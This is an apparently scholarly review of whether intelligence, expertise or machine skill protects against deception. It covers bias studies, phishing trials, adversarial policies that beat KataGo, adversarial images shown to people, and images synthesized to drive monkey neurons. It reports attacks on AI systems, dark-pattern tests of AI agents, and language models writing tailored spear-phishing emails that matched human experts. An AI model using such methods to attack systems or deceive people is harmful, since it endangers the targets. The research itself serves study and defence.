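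An agent may also click the wrong button because it navigates badly. *DECEPTICON* (2025) controls for this by testing agents on copies of its artificial pages with the dark pattern removed. It also scores whether the agent completed the task separately from whether the dark pattern worked, since an agent can buy the right product and still add unrequested insurance. Even with these controls, an agent and a person may accept the same unwanted offer for different reasons. A person may give in to a fifth request from fatigue, while an agent may treat the request as an instruction.

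## Whether intelligence and expertise protect people from deception

Intelligent or well-trained people might be harder to deceive in three ways. They might make fewer errors on average, better resist a deceiver who adapts to them, or notice more often when someone is fooling them. A person can have one of these strengths without the others, and most research has measured only the average error rate.

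### Cognitive ability and bias

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) compared university students' susceptibility to bias with their scores on a college admission test. Across seven studies, scores were unrelated to many classic biases, including anchoring, framing and the sunk-cost effect (continuing something because one has already paid for it). In a further experiment, students with higher scores did better on a few other problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe.

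The design of the experiments explains part of this. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* notes that framing and anchoring are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question. Someone who reads only that "400 people will die" has no other version to compare it with and, like a swindler's target, no hint that there is a problem to solve.

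Ability does help on some tests. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which people who were better at solving new problems also scored higher on tests of rationality. Such correlations are harder to find among students, who differ less in ability than the general population. The evidence is mixed even for framing. In 2006 Ellen Peters and colleagues reported that people who were poor with numbers were more easily swayed by whether an exam result appeared as 74% correct or 26% incorrect. Zhu and Feldman repeated the experiments with 860 Americans and broadly confirmed the findings.

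There is less evidence that ability helps people notice their own errors. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that students with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

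The psychologist Dan Kahan and colleagues made the stronger claim that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They showed 1,111 Americans results from an invented skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The 223 improvements make the cream look good, but the improvement rates were 75% with it and 84% without it. Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as a study of crime in cities that had banned concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun ban problem they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics.

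This result, known as motivated numeracy, has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, failed to reproduce it, although a guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which fixed its analysis plan in advance, again found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but it found no good evidence that numerical skill strengthened this tendency. Stanovich's group had earlier found the same sort of bias among students on 15 policy questions, and the bias was not smaller in the abler group on any of them. Ability therefore seems to give little protection from political bias, whether or not it makes the bias worse.

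Analytical thinking gives some protection against false news. In 2024 Mubashir Sultan and colleagues combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether headlines were true. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time. Older people and those who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true from false, though the stronger analytical thinkers were also more inclined to rate headlines that suited their politics as true. The headlines weren't tailored to individual readers, so the experiments measure average accuracy and provide little evidence about resistance to tailored lies.

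### Experts, and an opponent who looks for gaps

Irrelevant numbers also sway experts in their own field. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave 52 German legal professionals the file of a fictional shoplifting case and asked them to throw a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants said whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than that total, then chose a sentence. The sentences averaged 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9.

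Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had found something similar in 1987 with estate agents, who toured a real house after seeing either a high or a low asking price. Daniel Kahneman later wrote that the agents' valuations shifted by 41% of the gap between the two prices, compared with 48% for business students. An asking price carries some information, so part of that shift may be reasonable. More tellingly, the students admitted using the price, while the agents insisted they had ignored it.

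Scientists are experts at studying nature, which does not deliberately deceive them. In 1979 the physicist Peter Phillips used a $500,000 grant to set up a laboratory for psychical research at Washington University in St. Louis. The conjurer James Randi arranged for two teenage conjurers, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer there as psychics, in a hoax he called Project Alpha. Randi also sent Phillips a list of precautions and offered to help catch tricksters.

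The pair seemed to bend metal by thought. The laboratory measured each spoon beforehand and labelled it with a paper tag on a loop of string. The pair switched the tags, so the next measurement appeared to show that a spoon had changed. If a test was too strict, they complained until the researchers relaxed it. The laboratory tightened its controls in 1981 after warnings from Randi, and the pair's apparent powers largely disappeared. Randi revealed the hoax in 1983.

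Shaw and Edwards looked for the weakest step in the procedure, which inanimate objects such as spoons can't do. Randi knew which steps to protect because he had spent his career exploiting them. The case comes from a laboratory that hoped to find psychic powers, so it can't show how often scientists in general would fall for such tricks. It does show that careful measurement couldn't replace knowledge of how people cheat, and that the laboratory could easily have obtained that knowledge.

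### Who loses money to fraud

The stereotype of the fraud victim as old and ignorant is only partly right. Among people who reported fraud to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, 44% of those in their twenties said they had lost money, compared with 25% of those in their seventies. The older victims had a higher median loss, $803 compared with $480. These figures cover only people who filed a report, and older people may be more likely to report an attempt that failed.

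Financial knowledge does not reliably protect people either. A 2006 study for the NASD Investor Education Foundation, an American investor-protection body, found that victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than non-victims. This may be because people with money to invest tend to know more about investing and also attract more swindlers, rather than because knowledge made the victims careless. However, a 2014 study of 639 older Americans without dementia, by Bryan James and colleagues, found that those with weaker cognitive function and poorer financial and health literacy scored higher on a questionnaire about susceptibility to scams.

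### Phishing trials

Phishing emails imitate messages from a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Researchers can randomize these simulations and count the clicks, which is rarely possible in the study of fraud.

Phishing training does little to protect people. In a study published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. The choice of message mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update an email password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Trying several messages therefore helps an attacker much more than training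 helped the defender.

Studies of phishing training have had mixed results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment with 355 members of a university, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility compared with both rule-based training and no training. But Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) studied more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that showing people a training page after they clicked on a phishing email could make them more likely to fall for later ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which combined phishing tests with interviews of 25 employees, suggests that this may happen because training can make people overconfident.

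Even training that worked well would leave an organisation exposed, because the attacker often needs only one person to fail. If each of 200 employees has a 2% chance of clicking, and they act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Training that halved each person's risk would lower this only to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Language models have made it easy to write a separate message for each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. Of those sent ordinary scam emails from online databases, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for messages a model researched and wrote alone, and 56% for messages a model wrote with human help. The study is too small to rank the three kinds of tailored message, but it shows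 that similar people were much more likely to click on a tailored message than a generic one.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared messages that models wrote from people's public social media posts with 3,937 real targeted phishing emails from an industry database. More than 90% of the model-written messages were rated as personalized, compared with 8.6% of the real ones. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, but they suggest that most phishing in circulation was still far less personalized than the technology allowed.

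### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than this research suggests. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. He thinks communication survived because people check what they hear. They ask whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the speaker is in a position to know, and whether the speaker has a reason to lie. When these checks give no clear answer, people tend to reject the claim.

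Studies of mass persuasion support this. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and canvassing had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitic acts in places with a history of antisemitism but backfired in places without one. The argument also fits the 12% who clicked on generic scams. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suggested in 2012 that fraudsters who claim to be Nigerian princes deliberately tell an implausible story, so that only the most credulous people reply and the fraudsters waste no time on anyone else.

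Mercier's argument is weaker against a deceiver who can forge the evidence that people check. In the lottery scam that Stajano and Wilson describe, the victim had good reason to believe the story because a real helpline confirmed the numbers. A tailored phishing email uses the name of a colleague the reader trusts. Propaganda and advertising fail on average, but they send much the same message to millions of people. Someone who studies one person and adjusts the message could still succeed often.

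### Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

Machines allow a cleaner test of whether skill protects against an adaptive opponent. In the game of Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays better when it searches more.

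Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have produced just another good player. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

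The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The new attacker won over 97% of games against a version of KataGo that played at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning until a move or two before the capture.

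The attacker plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. People can also copy its strategy, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 2022. These results don't show that amateurs are more robust in general, because Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against KataGo, and nobody has trained one over a similar number of games against a frozen copy of a human amateur. Dezfouli and colleagues likewise found that their adversary for people had little effect on a simple learning algorithm.

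Repairs have only partly helped. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each repaired program. Each repaired program searched 65,536 positions per move in these tests.

| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added hand-made ring positions to its training | 56% |
| Attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds | 42% |
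| A transformer, a different network design, replaced the usual one | 78% |

The first two repairs worked well against the attackers used in training. The new attackers mostly won by changing the ring's size or the stones inside it. Human players find these differences trivial, but the program had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Another attacker, which used no ring, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched only 512 positions, but the trick worked less well against larger searches.

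Testing a repair only against the old attack can therefore be misleading. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid network that cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% in games that began with a ring on the board. Nobody trained a new attacker against it in those experiments.

The KataGo project began moving its main training run to transformers in August 2026 because they play better. The announcements do not mention the ring attack, and the result for Tseng and colleagues' transformer gives little reason to expect the change alone to stop it.

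Two reports from that summer show how much a program's ordinary strength can differ from its worst-case strength. In July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with solid, conventional play, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin needed a two-stone head start, and even with it, most observers had expected the program to win. In August, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be hopeless. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that this can work even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. Ke gave no record of such games, but his claim is consistent with the attacks that Pelrine and other strong players have carried out by hand.

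## Images made to fool machines are shown to people, 2018 to 2023

Experimenters cannot develop an attack on a fixed copy of a person, as they can with an image network, but they can show people pictures made to fool such networks. Few researchers tried this before 2018, because most assumed that these pictures had no effect on people.

### The belief that people are unaffected

Some of the early evidence for this belief came from handwritten digits. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) raised selected pixels to full intensity until a network misread each digit as another digit of their choice. The attack worked 97% of the time and changed an average of 32 of the image's 784 pixels. In an online study of 349 people, participants read 95.3% of the original digits correctly, and 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed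 no more than about 14% of the pixels. Accuracy fell to 71% when it had changed more. Papernot and colleagues concluded that people cannot perceive the changes that fool the network.

The study's figures support only the weaker conclusion that people can usually still read the digit. Accuracy fell by about five points, but the study did not report whether the extra errors matched the digits the attack was aimed at, and it did not test random changes of the same size for comparison. It therefore could not show whether the attack steered people toward those digits or only made the images harder to read.

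By 2017 there were hints that some attacks might affect people. Attacks designed to fool several networks at once, or to work from several angles, worked better on networks they weren't designed for, and the altered images sometimes looked a little like the objects the networks mistook them for. Elsayed and colleagues mention a picture of a cat that was altered so that networks would classify it as a computer from any angle. People could make out computer-like features in it. A sticker that made networks detect a toaster also looked rather like one.

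### Ten networks and a glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues designed their attack to fool ten networks at once. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for a perturbation that would make the networks give the other label in the pair while changing each pixel value by no more than 32 levels. They placed a simulated retina in front of the networks, a layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the attack from relying on detail that a viewer's eye would lose.

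The search minimized

−log P(target), where P(target) ∝ exp(average over the ten networks of log Pₖ(target)),

and Pₖ(target) is the probability that network k gives to the target label. This formula makes it hard to succeed by convincing only some of the networks. If one network gives the target a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, their ordinary average is about 0.46, but the formula gives only 0.23. Elsayed and colleagues then discarded any picture of this kind that failed to fool all ten. Depending on the category and the type of picture, the attacks also succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that had played no part in the design.

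Thirty-eight people looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. They had to press one of two buttons to classify the picture, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up in their error rate. The brief exposure also leaves less time for recurrent processing, which the attacked networks lack.

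An attacked picture might cause errors just because it is noisier. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the same pixel changes but no longer lined them up with the animal or vegetable. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of the two extra networks in at most 1.5% of cases.

People made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. The difference was clear for the pets and the vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. Many participants judged more than one pair of categories, which gives 91 combinations of person and pair. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them. A later analysis of the same data estimated the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

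Flipping leaves one other explanation open. An upright perturbation might hide a cat's ears, while the flipped one falls on the background. The viewer would then make more mistakes without seeing anything dog-like. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with a "false" condition, where neither answer was right. For example, they might alter a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and show it to someone who could answer only "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40 levels, and participants in all three groups chose the target more than half the time. The bias was reliable among quick answers but not among the slowest third.

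A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the effect might occur because cats and dogs look alike in a glimpse. That resemblance cannot explain why people called an aeroplane a dog more often when the attack aimed at "dog". The objection does limit what can be concluded from the cat-and-dog result, because Elsayed and colleagues did not test whether people would mistake a cat for something as different as a truck.

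The 2018 evidence that unhurried viewers generally still saw the original object was thin. It came mainly from the researchers' own inspection and an email survey of 13 participants. Members of the group later showed the cat and dog pictures to 50 people online with no time limit. These viewers mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the comparison pictures. Most attacks failed, but the 4.6-point difference is within the range found for brief viewing. The researchers accept that the perturbations may have partly hidden the animals. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that some common attacks fool even people who have enough time.

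### Guessing a machine's answer

Other researchers asked whether people can make sense of the networks' errors. Some adversarial examples are abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. A program generates the patterns and keeps changing them until a network confidently calls one a bagel or a robin. The 2015 paper that introduced these patterns described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

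Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that description in eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. The pictures included the patterns, the digits made by Papernot and colleagues, and photographs with a small patch of altered pixels in one corner. In nearly every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the machine more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to machine errors.

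In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
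| Patterns: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine possible answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

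The second column looks impressive partly because beating chance can be easy. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as beating chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. A random guesser has a (47/48)⁴⁸, or 36.4%, probability of no matches and a 37.2% probability of exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. The method would therefore count 26.4 + 18.6 = 45% of random guessers as beating chance. The observed 88% and 90% are well above that, but none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures or more.

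Agreement also depended heavily on the other labels available. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and gave people four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the other labels also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, one pattern contained a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, choosing from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. People could rule out most random alternatives by colour and shape alone, but had little reason to prefer "volcano" to "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp".

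Three further experiments by Dujmović and colleagues make it less likely that people and networks classify such patterns in the same way. With the same ten labels, people chose the network's label well above chance for one set of patterns and below chance for another, although the network was equally confident about both. They did no better than chance on static-like pictures that the team made with a standard gradient attack. They also still disagreed with the networks about patterns on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. With closely competing labels, two networks gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

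The two groups disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Dujmović and colleagues titled their first version *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019). Firestone reviewed the longer paper for the journal *eLife*, which published the correspondence. Firestone argued that his 2019 study with Zhou was meant only to refute the description "totally unrecognizable", and that even modest agreement was enough to do so. Dujmović and colleagues accepted this and withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound". They maintained that Zhou and Firestone had also made stronger claims, including one of "surprisingly universal agreement", which the averages do not support. The evidence suggests that some of these pictures contain clues to the machine's answer, but that the clues usually fit many other answers too.

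Even perfect agreement in the guessing task would not have shown that anyone was fooled. A participant can know that an image is just an orange blob and still work out that a machine might call it a bagel. Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and an image network that must choose from a list of labels cannot express that difference. Asking "What is this?" does not remove the problem if the participant must pick one of 48 labels and none of them is "an abstract pattern". The "false" condition of 2018 has the same weakness, since someone who recognized the aeroplane still had to answer "cat" or "dog". The attacked cats and dogs are better evidence that people were fooled, because participants could have given the right answer and more of them gave the wrong one.

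Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' famous altered panda, even in a forced choice. They thought the limits of human eyesight might explain this, even if people and networks recognize objects in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also make mistakes after changes that people can easily see, such as changes to an object's colour or pose. Their reply shows that eyesight cannot explain every difference between people and networks, but not whether people pick up anything from perturbations that change pixels by only a few intensity levels.

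### Nearly identical pairs, with no time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested such small perturbations. The team included most of the researchers from the 2018 study, and the first of their five main experiments is the 2018 experiment itself, not a replication. It has the same 38 participants (35 judged pets, 24 spiders and snakes, and 32 vegetables), and the paper's data statement says that Elsayed and colleagues originally presented it. The other four experiments are new.

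In the second, third and fourth experiments, participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and had to choose which looked more like a cat, for example. The researchers allowed changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so the visible content gave no reason to choose either, and even a very weak influence from the perturbations could determine the choice.

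The second experiment, with 389 people, used photographs that did belong to the category. For a photograph of a cat, for example, one version's perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other's lowered it. Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the first version 53% to 55% of the time. The judgment is a natural one, but the perturbations might simply have sharpened one cat and blurred the other.

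The third experiment, with 396 people, started with a photograph of something other than a cat. The researchers made two versions, altering one towards "cat" and giving the other the same perturbation reversed from left to right. Both were therefore changed by the same amount, and people chose the attacked version 55% to 57% of the time. But the reversed perturbation no longer lined up with the photograph, so one version could look more distorted than the other. A follow-up found that the attacked versions did look more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.

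The fourth experiment, with another 389 people, altered the two versions towards different categories, such as cat and truck. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Anyone who always preferred the sharper version, or always the more distorted one, would be right for one question and wrong for the other, and so average 50%. Participants again averaged 55% to 57%, so their choices must have depended on the question. However, the question can seem absurd, and people who have to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the task in different ways.

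Each design has a weakness, but sharpening cannot explain the result of the fourth experiment, and a strange question cannot explain the result of the second. The effect appeared for every category tested and grew with the perturbation budget. It was still reliable at 2 brightness levels, less than 1% of the range, which is far smaller than the 32 levels used in 2018 and comparable to the perturbations used against machines.

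At 2 levels, participants in the fourth experiment chose the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in designing the attack did so on 85.3%. Both figures come from transfer attacks, so the network had no disadvantage from the attacker knowing its weights. The gap is wider than it looks, because guessing alone gives 50%. Suppose that the perturbation decides some share q of the choices and that the rest are coin tosses. The predicted version then wins with probability

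q + (1 − q)/2 = ½ + q/2,

so q is 4% for people and about 71% for the network. One person would have to make about 2,400 choices before a score of 52% stood out from chance by the usual statistical standard. The researchers could detect the effect only because they combined the answers of hundreds of people.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a plain-language account of the study, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and suggest that a person looking at a vase of flowers may register a hint of "cat" too faint to notice. The 2018 and 2023 papers both raise the possibility that altering a politician's photograph could make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. Neither tested this, and an alteration that slightly influences a forced choice between two pictures may not affect someone who sees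 only one and already has an opinion of the politician.

The result is compatible with Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture about the bananas and the crocodile, because participants compared two versions without having to say what either showed. People made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single attacked pictures. The 2023 experiments therefore show that an attacker can slightly bias a comparison in a chosen direction, but not that changes this small make people misidentify ordinary objects.

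### Why some networks' images affect people more

The fifth experiment compared two network designs. A convolutional network, partly inspired by the visual system, passes the same small filters over every part of a picture and builds up larger patterns in stages. A self-attention network, originally designed for language, cuts the picture into patches and lets information from any patch affect the processing of any other. Veerabadran and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pictures, and both reached about 86% accuracy on ImageNet.

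They first repeated the fourth experiment with perturbations from each design. People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time with the convolutional attack and 52.5% with the self-attention attack, a difference that could be due to chance. The fifth experiment compared the two attacks side by side, which was a more sensitive test. At 16 levels, 396 people saw one version of a photograph from each design, both altered towards the same category, and chose the one that looked more like that category. They picked the self-attention version a little over 60% of the time.

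The most likely reason is that self-attention networks, like people, rely somewhat more on shape and less on texture than convolutional networks do. In a test with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention networks followed the shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional ones 41.7%. The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges are probably just part of the explanation. The experiment did not isolate the effect of relying on shape, and the two designs differ in other ways.

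The convolutional attacks did not work better on people, which suggests that the shared sensitivity does not depend on a network being built like the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The small bias fits the idea that some of the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues are entangled with patterns people recognize. An attack's effect on people may therefore depend on which features the attacked network has learned. Later studies obtained much larger effects by designing their attacks on robust models.

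## Images designed to control neurons, 2019 to 2026

The 2018 and 2023 experiments used pictures made with networks that were trained to label photographs and had not been fitted to the viewers' own brains. Neuroscientists who record from animals can target neurons more accurately. They fit a network to the recorded activity, use it to design an image, and check whether the animal's neurons respond as predicted.

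### How the loop works

The researchers first show an animal hundreds or thousands of pictures and record how strongly its neurons fire. Each electrode usually picks up several neighbouring neurons, which together are called a site. The researchers then pass the same pictures through a network that has already learned to recognize objects. For a picture x, one of the network's layers produces a long list of numbers, f(x), and the researchers look for weights w that make the sum

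predicted response = w · f(x)

match the site's measured firing rate as closely as possible. The network with its new weights now stands in for the site. Unlike the brain, it has a gradient that the researchers can compute, so they can adjust an image step by step until the predicted response is as high as they can get it. Finally, they show the image to the animal and measure the real response.

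The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes this closed loop as a source of causal evidence about how well a network matches a brain. The loop also has the form of a transfer attack from the model to the brain. Unlike in the attacks on human viewers, the experimenters can use the neurons' responses to correct the model and then attack again.

### The first demonstrations

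Three groups published such experiments in 2019. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, in three macaque monkeys. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their data, describes the 640 grey pictures they started from, each showing a computer-drawn object on a random background. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) describes their two goals for the synthetic images. One was to make a chosen recording site fire more strongly than it did for hundreds of natural-looking pictures. The other was to excite one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The synthetic images did better than the natural-looking ones on this second goal too.

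Edgar Walker and colleagues used the same kind of loop on the primary visual cortex of mice, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. The images from the fitted network often excited neurons there more than small striped patches that the researchers had tuned to each neuron, although textbooks describe these neurons as responding best to such patches.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a neuron's own responses, rather than a model of the neuron, to find images that excited it. They recorded from the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognizing objects. A generative network turned lists of numbers into images, and a genetic algorithm created new lists from the ones whose images had made the neuron fire most. The evolved images excited neurons more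 than large numbers of natural images did. They were something like a supernormal stimulus for a single neuron and, like the cuckoo's begging call, were shaped by the responses of the real target.

All three groups could use any image they liked, so their results show that experimenters can steer neurons, but not that a small change to an ordinary photograph would be enough to do it.

### Small changes to ordinary photographs

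Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, put a limit on the change. For a site i with response rᵢ, they defined its sensitivity around a photograph x as the largest shift that any change δ within the budget ε can cause:

sᵢ(x, ε) = maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|.

They averaged this over many photographs and divided it by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means that the attack shifts the response by as much as the response typically varies between photographs. Dividing by σᵢ allows comparison between a brain site, measured in spikes per second, and a unit in an artificial network, whose output has no physical scale.

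The experiment covered 21 IT sites and ran for six days. The model began as a robust network with random connections to the sites. Each day, the monkey saw clean and attacked photographs, every one for a tenth of a second. Guo and colleagues then retrained the whole network on the responses and designed new attacks for the next day. At a budget of 1, the effect on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Random noise of the same length had much less effect, as did blending the photograph slightly into another one. This helps explain why neuroscientists had thought these neurons were insensitive to such small changes.

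On the last day, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two robust networks. Small changes to the images also overrode the sites' usual preferences. For example, a site that normally fires strongly for one category of object and weakly for dogs would fire strongly for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, although the altered photograph usually did not look like the preferred category.

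| L2 length of the change | Average change per value (root mean square, of 255 levels) | What Guo and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Sites already responded to the change, while people asked whether two pictures were identical were right 51% of the time, with 50% expected from guessing |
| 4 | 2.6 | On average, enough to raise the response to a non-preferred photograph to the level of preferred ones |
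| 10 | 6.6 | Non-preferred photographs drove sites to about 310 spikes per second, against 216 for the most preferred categories |

These budgets are far below the L2 length of about 49 that Elsayed and colleagues allowed in their test on people. Guo and colleagues point out that with a budget above 20, an attacker could paste in part of another object.

The measured sensitivity of the brain sites is a lower bound. Sensitivity is defined by the worst possible change to an image, but the researchers could try only changes that their imperfect model suggested, and a better model might have found worse ones. For the artificial units, they had the true gradients and kept the best of 100 attacks from different starting points. Better attacks on the brain sites could therefore only widen the gap between the sites and the robust units. Their averaging was also cautious. Neurons never respond identically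 twice, so the average size of the difference between two responses is above zero even when the pictures are the same. To avoid counting this noise as an effect, the researchers counted a shift as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise.

Every site was sensitive, and the three sites that the researchers examined more closely were sensitive to changes in most of the individual photographs. Guo and colleagues conclude that adversarial images for these neurons lie close to any starting picture, as they do for artificial networks. This is the closest finding in the brain to the third claim, that almost any input lies close to one that causes an error. But a change in a neuron's firing rate does not show that the image was misidentified.

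### From neurons to perception

Guo and colleagues find it paradoxical that primate vision seems so stable when its neurons' responses are so easy to change. They suggest that perception may be less robust than people think, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining the responses of many.

The second explanation could work as follows. Suppose a later brain area identifies objects by averaging 1,000 IT sites, each measured in units of its own σ. An attack that moves only one site, by 5σ, changes the average by 0.005σ. An attack that moves all 1,000 sites by 0.1σ in the same direction changes it by 0.1σ, which is 20 times as much. Perception can therefore be stable even if individual neurons are sensitive, but averaging would not protect it against an attacker who can push many neurons the same way.

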